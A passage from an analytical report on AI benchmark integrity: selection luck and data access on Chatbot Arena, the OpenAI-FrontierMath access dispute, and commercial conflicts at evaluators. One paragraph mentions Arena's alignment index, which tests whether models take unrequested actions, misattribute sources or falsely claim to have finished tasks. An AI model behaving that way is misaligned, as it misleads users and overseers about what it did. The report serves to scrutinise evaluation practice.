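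Basic statistics can settle most of this disagreement. Suppose that all the variants are equally good and their chance errors follow a bell curve. The highest of ten scores will then be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The excess is 2.0 standard errors for 27 variants and 2.25 for 50. With the standard errors given above, that produces the following advantages:

| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each | After 10,000 votes each |
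|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate an advantage of 17.7 points. Their formula, σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error and N the number of variants, gives an upper limit that is close to the true average only when N is very large. The true average here is about 14 points, between their figure and Arena's 11. The two sides' estimates of the advantage from luck alone are therefore fairly close, and both are much smaller than 100 points.

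They disagree mainly about variants that really differ. In that case the winner is partly better and partly lucky:

real share of the gain = (true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (standard error)²).

The true spread is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. If the true spread equals the standard error, half of the gain is real. The next table applies the formula to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

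| True spread | Winner's average lead over the typical variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 | 13 |
| 6.3 points | 18 points | 9 | 9 |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ, the more the company gains in total and the less of that gain is due to luck. For a company to gain 50 points from 20 variants, as in the revised simulation, the variants' measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant received 3,000 votes, luck would explain only about three of the 50 points. Arena is therefore right that most of the gain would reflect a real difference in how voters judge the models.

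The scores of Meta's 27 variants are private, so nobody outside Arena and Meta knows how much they varied. Without knowing that, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta gained 13 points or 40.

### Is it a problem to find a better model?

*Feedback on Figure 7* says that a real difference between variants is "not a problem", because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help select the best model. The Decoder quotes Arena making a similar defence, that optimising models for the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing".

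This argument is good if buyers want the same things as Arena's voters. A company that tests 27 chat assistants and releases the most popular one gives its customers a more popular assistant, so its score should be higher.

The argument is weaker if people use the ranking as a guide to general ability, as many do. A variant can win votes with a friendlier tone or a more attractive layout without being better at difficult work. Willison, an independent software developer, complained that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well on Arena. The Llama 4 episode is the clearest example of tuning for votes. In the live test described below, Cohere's two identical checkpoints scored 17 points apart with four models between them, so adjacent places were about four points apart. If places near the top were similarly spaced, Maverick's fall from second to 32nd would correspond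 to more than 100 points, far more than luck in choosing among 27 variants could produce.

Private tests can also distort comparisons between companies. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer tests many variants while the rival submits only one. The simulation probably overstates the advantage from private testing, because it assumes that the rival chooses its one model without useful information. Real developers compare candidates on their own tests and sometimes with their own human raters.

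### Do fresh votes remove the luck?

Arena's other defence is that new votes gradually correct a lucky score. New votes do correct the part of the score that came from luck, immediately if Arena discards the votes it collected before the release and more slowly if it combines them with the new ones.

If the score of Meta's best variant were 13 points too high after 3,000 private votes, 2,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about 8 points, because the private votes would still make up 60% of the total. Reducing the excess to one point would take around 36,000 new votes.

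LMArena (2025) promised to mark some scores as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes, but did not say it would then drop the earlier votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena did drop earlier votes in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. Doing the same for every privately tested model would completely remove the advantage from luck, but confidence intervals would be wider for the first few weeks.

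### The experiment on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. They then submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

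Arena answered that the identical models had overlapping confidence intervals and that the difference was therefore statistical noise. The published margins were about ±21 points, which means a standard error of about 11 points for each score and 15 for the difference. Two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

Arena is right that this result does not reveal a fault in its scoring. But the objection still stands, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from this noise. With two identical models and a standard error of 11 points, choosing the higher score gives an average advantage of about 6 points. The experiment's result is consistent with this figure, although a single pair cannot test it very precisely.

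The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, which is decent evidence of a real difference even though the two intervals overlap slightly. The evidence would be weaker if the researchers had picked this pair from several, and the paper does describe the two scores as "the extreme ends". Cohere considered both versions strong final candidates, so the result suggests that a developer can use Arena to find real differences that its own tests had not settled.

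Arena says that any gain beyond noise must come from a better model. That is probably correct in this case, but the gain would still have moved Cohere up nine places.

### Who received the votes and the prompts?

Arena can give developers data on visitors' requests as well as scores. When a model takes part in a battle, Arena sends the visitor's request to the computers that run the model, so a company that runs its own models sees every request they receive. A developer whose model runs on another company's computers had to ask Arena for a sample of up to 20% of that model's battles.

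Singh and colleagues estimated from the public battle counts that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. By their estimate, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8%, 68 times as much as four leading academic and nonprofit laboratories combined.

Arena objected to a related figure, which gave open-source models only 8.8%. Its own statistics showed 40.9% for open models. The paper counts only models with the most permissive licences as "open source" and puts Llama and Gemma in a separate open-weight category. If the 8.8% for open-source models and the 29.7% for open-weight models refer to the same data, they add up to 38.5%, close to Arena's number. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about what "open" means.

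Part of the imbalance followed from published rules. In May 2025 LMArena gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes. After that, models in the top ten had a weight of 3 and most others had a weight of 1 or less, so a top-ten model appeared at least three times as often as most others. Arena said that this improved the experience for visitors, who would rather talk to good models. The rule applied equally to all developers, but it sent more data to large companies because they have most of the leading models.

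The paper's most striking comparison exaggerates how much more often Google's and OpenAI's models appeared in battles than Reka's. It uses the highest daily share of battles, which was 34% for models from Google and OpenAI and 3.3% for Reka. Google had about 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances to record a high maximum. The paper criticises Arena scores for the same bias.

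Even so, two new private models appeared at very different rates. On 31 January, a Google variant called "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles in the sample. On 9 March, a Reka variant appeared in five of 151. Chance cannot explain this tenfold gap, and a rule that gives all new models the same weight could explain it only if many more new models were competing on 9 March.

Private variants also collect data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

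### Can a developer train for the Arena?

Access to past prompts is more useful to a company if users later send similar ones. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message prompts that Cohere's models had received. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by a fifth on average. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

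They then trained three versions of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. One used no data from Arena battles, and the others used 30% and 70%. Each version answered the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a test Arena built from difficult user requests. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
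|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, did not improve, so the training seems to have helped it with Arena-style requests rather than improved it overall.

Arena replied, correctly, that ArenaHard differs from the Arena itself. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model judge, while the real site uses new requests and human voters. If human voters had reacted exactly as GPT-4o did, the improvement would have been about 200 Arena points, but nobody tested whether they would.

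Singh and colleagues support their method by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings, but that figure comes from comparing ordinary models with one another. A model trained specifically on Arena data could improve more on ArenaHard than in people's votes. The training examples may also have contained answers from stronger models, so some of the gain may have come from imitating those answers rather than from knowing what visitors ask.

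The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* partly accepts the objection. Its abstract now says the gain of up to 112% was "on ArenaHard", whereas the earlier abstract said "on the arena distribution". The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model with similar prompts, but it is still unknown how many points the data adds on the live leaderboard.

Arena limits how many votes it counts for the most common prompts, which reduces the influence of repeated prompts. It strengthened this filter in July 2025 and reported at the time that the filter removes about 10% of all votes.

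### What happens when models disappear?

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models they studied averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They call all 205 "silently deprecated", but this is probably too many, because Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired. If those 47 are all among the 243, at least nine of them must also be among the 205. That would leave between 158 and 196 models retired without notice, more than three times the number officially listed.

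According to the study, Arena retired 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models, compared with 80% of closed models. That difference is modest, and the age of the models may explain part of it. The more serious criticism is that Arena did not announce the retirements, so outsiders could not check whether it had followed its own rules.

Removing a model can also affect the scores of the remaining models. The prompts on Arena change over time. English fell from more than 80% of prompts in April 2023 to little more than half by January 2025, while Russian grew from 1% to nearly 16%. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a score based mainly on English prompts.

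Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model D lost 90% of its battles against model B on the first task but won 80% on the second. When D left halfway through, before the second task became common, the final ranking of all four models changed. The researchers chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that the error can happen but not how large it is on Arena.

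In July 2025 Arena introduced weights that make rare pairings count more and common ones less. Arena says in its policy that the scores therefore "remain unbiased" however often each model appears. Weighting can correct for a model having too few votes, but it cannot supply votes on new kinds of request for a model that is no longer on the site.

### What had changed by late 2026?

The paper ends with five recommendations. Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, partly adopts some of them.

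| Recommendation | Arena's rules in late October 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants and forbid withdrawals | Developers receive private results and may withdraw an unreleased model; its score is preliminary after release | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants per company | Several variants allowed, subject to Arena's capacity | No |
| Retire models by clear rules that outsiders can check | Public list of retired models, but only examples of reasons for retiring one | Partly |
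| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty, not to favour leading models | Public models usually have equal chances, with unspecified adjustments | Partly |
| Disclose all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | Retirements are public; private variants and sampling rates are not | Partly |

Arena has fixed the particular problem that Llama 4 exposed. A company that wants a model's score on the leaderboard before the model's official launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or the publication of the score.

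Arena has also become much more open about its calculations. It publishes its ranking code and has kept a changelog since July 2025, where it sometimes reports unflattering discoveries. In May 2026, for example, it started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles halfway through. Visitors in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena described both biases and added terms to its formula to correct them.

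On other points, Arena's rules have become vaguer. The May 2025 version gave exact sampling weights. The 30 April version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentioned only "increased sampling" for new or leading models. The October version refers to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", so outsiders can no longer compare the sampling rule with what happens on the site.

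In May 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July onwards, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its current policy, Arena says it releases "a fraction" of its data, yet still claims that anyone can audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the method using the code and this sample, but they cannot recalculate the full ranking without all the votes.

Arena's warning label now covers many more models, but the rule for removing it is less specific. In May 2025, a score was marked provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and the label stayed until 2,000 new votes had come in. Since September 2025, every model that Arena tested anonymously before release starts with a preliminary score, which stays preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes.

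A developer can therefore still test 27 variants, see all the scores and release the highest-scoring one without disclosing the other 26. A private result now requires at least 1,000 votes. With that many votes each, the top score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high by chance.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) proposed adding a footnote beside each leading model with the number of variants tested and their scores. Arena already has this information. The number alone would let readers estimate the largest likely effect of luck, and the scores would show how much the variants differed. Developers might object to revealing the scores of unreleased models, but Arena could still publish the number without naming or describing the variants.

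## What did the FrontierMath dispute show about hidden funding and access?

Arena gave developers private scores for their own models. One developer owned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath itself, without the public knowing.

### From launch to disclosure

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, and the leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The first version of the paper did not mention who had paid for the work, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post on a discussion forum.

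On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a footnote to the fifth version of its paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes the footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." "Support" could have meant anything from advice to full funding, and Epoch AI did not mention in the footnote that OpenAI could see the problems.

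The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the mathematicians had known nothing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, published in Fortune, Meyer (2025) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, had described its presentation of o3 in those words. Marcus asked whether OpenAI had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about this when the article was published.

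### The terms of the contract

Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in more detail. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the main terms were these:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It receives the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set.
- Epoch AI may test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results.
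- Epoch AI may not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.
- Epoch AI was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

The freedom to publish meant that OpenAI could not suppress a bad score. But the rule on sharing let OpenAI, one of the companies being ranked, veto any outside audit of the test and any rival's request for the same access. OpenAI also controlled when the public learned of its role. Epoch AI waited at least six weeks for permission to disclose it, and did not explain why in its account.

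OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems, but Besiroglu described this as a "verbal agreement". Outsiders have no text to consult, so they cannot tell whether the promise also bars OpenAI from using the problems to choose between candidate models.

Besiroglu also cited a holdout set, unseen by OpenAI, that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but Epoch AI had not finished making it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said at about the same time that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on "the holdout set we are developing".

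The set of 50 problems would also not be fully unseen, because Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the problem statements and withhold only the solutions. Epoch AI later confirmed that OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in the main part of the test.

### What the evidence supports

Critics made three separate complaints, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

Readers did not know how closely OpenAI was tied to the test, and Epoch AI has admitted that it did not communicate this clearly enough. In December 2024, someone comparing o3's 25% with the 2% of earlier models could not have known that OpenAI owned the problems and its rivals had never seen them. The economist Paul Romer treated this as fatal, writing in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* of "the collapse of Frontier Math".

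Jason Rute, who researches AI and mathematical proof, thought critics were much too hard on Epoch AI, although he agreed that it had made a "huge mistake". In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), he pointed out that earlier benchmarks were usually public, so any company could train on them, and that OpenAI had itself written a well-known test of theorem proving. This is a fair defence of the test's quality, but it does less to excuse the secrecy, because readers can discount scores only if they know who has seen the test.

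The complaint about the mathematicians is also well founded. They received roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem and agreed in writing to keep the problems confidential. Many assumed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, later wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Epoch AI cannot blame all of this silence on OpenAI, because the contract allowed Epoch AI to mention an AI company.

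Some contributors worried about the risks of advanced AI and might have refused to help a company build it. Nobody has published a count of how many would have refused. One contributor, a mathematician, commented on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* and described guessing from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI. The mathematician drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it, and in hindsight thought staying had been right. Other contributors may not have guessed, or may have decided differently.

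The most serious complaint, that OpenAI used the problems to develop o3, remains an allegation. The company could have done so because it had access to them, but access alone does not show that it trained on them.

OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems, by running the test at any time to see which changes improved its models. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* suggests that if o3 relied on a second model to judge each step of its reasoning, OpenAI could have used the mathematicians' solutions to check that model's judgments. The post presents this only as a possibility.

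A commenter replied that the advantage would be small because OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for the same purpose, or hire mathematicians to write more. OpenAI had plenty of money, so this is probably right in the long run, but it is less convincing in the short run because ready-made sets of research-level problems with worked solutions were rare in 2024.

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, eventually responded that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". In a statement collected by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, he added that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had frozen the training data, and looked at o3's results only after picking the final version for the announcement. The denial is specific and covers indirect use as well as training. But it comes from an interested party, outsiders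 cannot check it, and it does not cover later models.

### Epoch AI's own results

Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, shortly after the model's public release. o3 scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. There was a similar gap for OpenAI's smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32%, while Epoch AI got 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

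Epoch AI said the differences may have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, let the models compute for longer, or tested them on different problems. OpenAI had used a November 2024 version with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later one with 290.

The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap for o3. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set still included all 180, those answers would give o3 about 16% even if it failed the other 110 problems, but it scored about 10%.

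The released model also differed from the one demonstrated in December. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had since optimised it for cost and speed, according to Candid.Technology. At the announcement, OpenAI's Mark Chen had said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used an unusually large amount of computing per problem. Business Ghana concluded that 25% was probably an upper bound and that OpenAI had not exactly lied. Readers who remembered only that figure would still have expected too much from the released model.

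The low score is mild evidence against the worst suspicion, that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. The released version presumably shared much of its training with the December version, so if that training had included the solutions, it should have reproduced many of them without a large computing budget. A score of 10% is hard to reconcile with widespread memorisation, though it does not rule out subtler kinds of help.

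Holdout results for later models point the same way. Tier 4 offers the cleaner comparison because OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions of the withheld problems. GPT-5 Pro, and later GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, did better on these than on the problems OpenAI has. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, five of them withheld, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others. Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro.

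The models solved many of the same problems, and the withheld ones may be easier, so these results are not three independent confirmations. The results also cannot settle the argument about o3's original score, because Tier 4 did not exist in December 2024. The best check would have been to run OpenAI's December version of o3, with OpenAI's settings, on unseen problems. Neither organisation appears to have published such a test.

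The 25% score that caused the dispute now looks small. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems between them. But exclusive access was not necessary for a high score, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected test in June.

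### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI could not easily undo the original contract, and OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4 when the dispute began. OpenAI therefore also has exclusive access to part of Tier 4, but Epoch AI withheld a larger share of these problems, including both the statements and the solutions.

In June 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access, tell all contributors about funding without being asked, and name each benchmark's funders at release.

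Disclosure has been much better since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the corrected test, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch AI's posts about new OpenAI records give the exact number of problems that OpenAI can see. The disclosure also reaches people who never visit Epoch AI's website, because Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) includes it in its chart notes and adds that OpenAI's own models are among those tested.

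In 2025 Epoch AI listed the amounts of its larger donations but still gave no figure for its OpenAI contract, so readers could not judge how much Epoch depended on OpenAI for funding.

Epoch AI's newer mathematics tests avoid the old arrangement. The announcement of FrontierMath: Open Problems names its funder, Schmidt Sciences, in the first line, and Epoch AI sells the collection's answer-checking programs to everyone on the same terms. If a buyer's model solves a problem, the buyer must notify Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. Contributors therefore know in advance that AI companies may use their work, and they have a claim to some of the credit.

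FrontierMath Erdős has public problems and code, and it addresses the confusion over computing budgets that affected o3. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within the standard budget, and five in all with larger budgets and repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts only the two in the score and reports the extra attempts separately. It also gives the costs, which were roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run and more than $220,000 for all attempts. If OpenAI had presented o3's result this way, the later score of 10% would have surprised fewer people. However, the announcement does not name a funder, which falls short of the promise Epoch AI made in 2025.

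### One sentence for each complaint

| Complaint | Sentence that would have met it | Where it belonged |
|---|---|---|
| Readers did not know about OpenAI's role | OpenAI paid for this test, owns it, and can see most of the problems and solutions, which no other developer can. | The paper of November 2024 |
| Mathematicians did not know who would use their work | An AI company is paying for your problems, will own them and will receive your solutions. | The invitation to contribute |
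| OpenAI may have used the problems in development | None | |

Benchmark disclosures have to cover access as well as funding. The December footnote disclosed OpenAI's support, but readers still could not tell that OpenAI, which developed o3, had the answers. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose both, so it would have had to negotiate better terms or delay the launch.

Even full disclosure at launch would have come too late for the mathematicians, because they had already handed over their work. Epoch AI could have told them at least that an AI company was paying. Its account is less clear about whether the contract also let it mention ownership and access.

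Disclosure could not have resolved the complaint that OpenAI might use the problems in developing its models. A written promise not to use them would have been better than a verbal one, because breaking it would have carried a greater legal risk, but outsiders still could not have checked whether OpenAI kept it. To resolve the complaint, Epoch AI would have had to withhold the problems from OpenAI until it had tested o3 itself.

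Running a benchmark can be expensive. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* estimated that OpenAI had spent about $400,000 on computing for a test other than FrontierMath, as much as two or three researchers' salaries at Epoch AI. But a developer can pay for the computing without owning the test. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath in July 2025, xAI paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement, and published a Tier 4 score of 2%.

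## What conflicts arise when evaluators sell to the companies they rank?

xAI's payment to Epoch AI covered one evaluation, and Epoch AI disclosed it. Arena and Artificial Analysis sell to AI developers as a regular business, and outsiders generally don't know how much each developer pays.

Both companies need the income because testing has become expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that startups and academic laboratories struggled to afford to reproduce developers' results on reasoning models. The founders of Artificial Analysis say in the podcast episode *Artificial Analysis* that their first tests cost only hundreds of dollars, but that costs have since risen enormously. AI developers have plenty of money and a strong interest in the results, so they are natural customers.

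### When the ranked company is a customer

Arena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), its annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. An annualised figure is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Arena was probably earning about $8 million a month by June. Customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly if a few large customers left.

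In October, investors put another $200 million into Arena at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round. Both have also invested in companies that Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

Customers of Arena's AI Evaluations service receive an analysis of how Arena's users judged a model, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates. LMArena's launch announcement, *New Product*, says the service is meant to help customers improve their models. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which help developers refine their models after the main training. A developer can therefore pay Arena for information that helps it climb Arena's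 public ranking.

Even if Arena is honest and applies identical rules to every model, a customer can gain an advantage by learning more about what voters like. If this knowledge raised a model's win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 53%, the model would gain 21 points on Arena's scale. By comparison, a company would gain 13 points through luck by choosing the best of 27 equally good private variants after 3,000 votes each. Voters would prefer the improved model, but a developer that couldn't afford the service would not have had the same help. LMArena promised flexible pricing for nonprofits and makers of open-weight models, which should reduce this disadvantage, though the announcement gives no prices.

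Along with the October investment, Arena announced a safety ranking called the alignment index, which tests whether models take actions the user did not request, attribute facts or statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, IT之家 reports. The models may simply behave differently, so these positions are not evidence of favouritism. But a developer could use a good safety ranking to reassure regulators as well as customers, so the conflict matters more here than in a ranking of chat assistants.

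### Who pays and owns Artificial Analysis?

Artificial Analysis sells research to enterprises and private tests to companies that build AI. Its founders say that the private tests are separate from the public rankings and that the rankings have no business model.

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) also advertises "AI Launch Support", a publicity service that offers "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". A developer doesn't need to buy this to get a public score, so buying it is not the same as paying for a better score. But a developer with a disappointing score has little reason to buy brand assets, so the evaluator can sell more when its customers do well.

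An evaluator can also help a customer without changing any score. The founders confirmed in January 2026 that they hand-pick the models shown by default in the website's charts. The interviewer had noticed ServiceNow, a business software company, among the better-known developers in the charts. Visitors can change the selection, but many probably don't, so a default place is valuable publicity. There is no evidence that ServiceNow or anyone else paid for a place.

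On its home page, Artificial Analysis names eight backers, without the size of their stakes. Several have had ties to companies with an interest in the rankings:

- Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who ran the startup programme that Artificial Analysis joined, went to work for Meta in 2025.
- Adam D'Angelo has served on OpenAI's board.
- Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models.
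- Guillermo Rauch runs Vercel, which has contributed a test to one of the company's indexes.

The other three backers are Andrew Ng, Charlie Songhurst and Shawn Wang. DeepLearning.AI, which Ng founded, disclosed his investment in its article on testing costs. Wang interviewed the company's founders on Latent Space, the podcast he hosts, where they said that nobody pays to be on the website.

None of these ties shows that an investor influenced a ranking. They do mean that financial independence involves owners as well as customers.

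### When a test's author sells a related product

Cognition, Zapier and Surge AI, whose tests make up a quarter of the Intelligence Index, each sell something related to the test they wrote.

| Author | Test | Weight | What the author sells | Effect of 10 more points on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | A coding agent | 1.5 index points |
| Zapier | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Connections between office applications | 0.5 index points |
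| Surge AI | GDP.pdf | 5% | Training data | 0.5 index points |

Cognition has the most influence. Ten extra points on FrontierCode would exceed the published gap between first and second place. Cognition has trained its own coding models, such as SWE-1.5 in 2025, but its agent also relies on other companies' models. If those companies compete for high scores on FrontierCode, they improve a component of Cognition's product at their own expense.

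This may be good for everyone else too, because most software teams want code that maintainers will accept. But Cognition's idea of good coding may suit its own product better than other people's work, and outsiders can't judge how far it does because the tasks are private.

Surge AI has a different conflict, because it can sell practice material for GDP.pdf, a test that it wrote. The test is already public, so Surge AI would not have to leak anything, but it presumably knows better than anyone what makes the tasks difficult. The best score was only 33% when version 5 came out, so training could raise scores a lot. A gain of 20 points on the test would add one point to a model's index score.

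Cognition, Zapier and Surge AI made none of the six models that led at least one test in version 5. Their interests as authors therefore lie mainly in what the index rewards and in their dealings with model developers, rather than in winning the ranking themselves.

A good argument for using such tests anyway is that companies that use AI models every day know which tasks matter and where models fail, and few academic groups have that experience. Artificial Analysis also runs the tests itself, so the authors don't produce the scores. In January its founders said that partnerships with leading companies required care, but that they were comfortable with them given "the right disclosure". Naming a test's author meets part of that condition, but readers would also need to know whether the author sells anything to the developers being ranked.

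### When partners help design the index

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and repair security flaws in software. It created the index with a group of companies called the Cyber Index Alliance.

Two of the index's three tests came from partners. Collinear AI contributed 120 private tasks in which a model must find a vulnerability in real software and fix it without breaking anything else. Vercel contributed a private test that compares the vulnerabilities a model finds with an expert-verified list. The third test has 131 tasks from a dataset by a Berkeley research group.

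IBM and Nvidia advised on the index's scope and methods, so they helped set the rules for a kind of ranking in which their own models could compete. Both companies develop language models, and Artificial Analysis has ranked IBM's Granite and Nvidia's Nemotron models in its general index.

Advice on scope can affect the result as much as advice on scoring. In the first version of the Cyber Index, models receive source code and have to find and repair flaws, but they don't have to build a working attack. The index also leaves out incident response, which Artificial Analysis plans to add. These choices are reasonable for an index about defence, but a model gets no credit for responding well to a live attack. A partner that knew its model's strengths could argue for testing them without mentioning the model.

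To its credit, Artificial Analysis lists each partner's contribution on the launch page. It discloses that IBM and Nvidia gave advice, but not what they recommended or whether it followed their advice. Vercel's position is more complicated because its chief executive is also an investor in Artificial Analysis.

### How much do the safeguards protect?

Artificial Analysis' best-known safeguard is its "mystery shopper" policy. A developer that gives Artificial Analysis private access to a model before launch could provide a better model than the one it later sells, so the company repeats its intelligence and speed tests through accounts that do not identify it. It tells developers about the policy, and its founders say no developer has ever objected.

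Testing a model through an ordinary account is a good defence against a developer that tries to deceive the evaluator, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from favouring a developer it wants to please. The evaluator also can't test this way until the model is on sale, which is too late for some readers because the first headlines may already have appeared.

Free public testing removes the simplest way to buy a result. LMArena promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and to always devote a "sizable portion" of its sampling to public and open-source models. The second promise is less clear than the first because it gives no number, so nobody can tell whether LMArena has kept it.

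Arena publishes its ranking code, so outsiders can check that the formula has no special term for customers, but the code doesn't show whether Arena collected and filtered the votes fairly.

The evaluators' strongest defence is that selling a ranking would destroy their business. The founders of Artificial Analysis say their work would be useless if it were not independent, and that developers want assurance that no competitor can manipulate the results. This defence is persuasive because the customers compete with one another. An evaluator that favoured one would hurt the others, who also pay and have the expertise to notice.

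But the argument depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a customer that provides a tenth of an evaluator's revenue, and therefore about a tenth of its value, threatens to leave unless it gets a favour. If exposure would make the evaluator worthless, granting the favour loses money on average whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%. Selling first place would almost certainly be riskier than that, but choosing a test that suits the customer slightly better, or publishing its good result a day earlier, might not be.

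### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies face a similar conflict, and a change in who paid them gave researchers a chance to measure the conflict's effect. In 1970, Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds. Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it also switched to charging companies.

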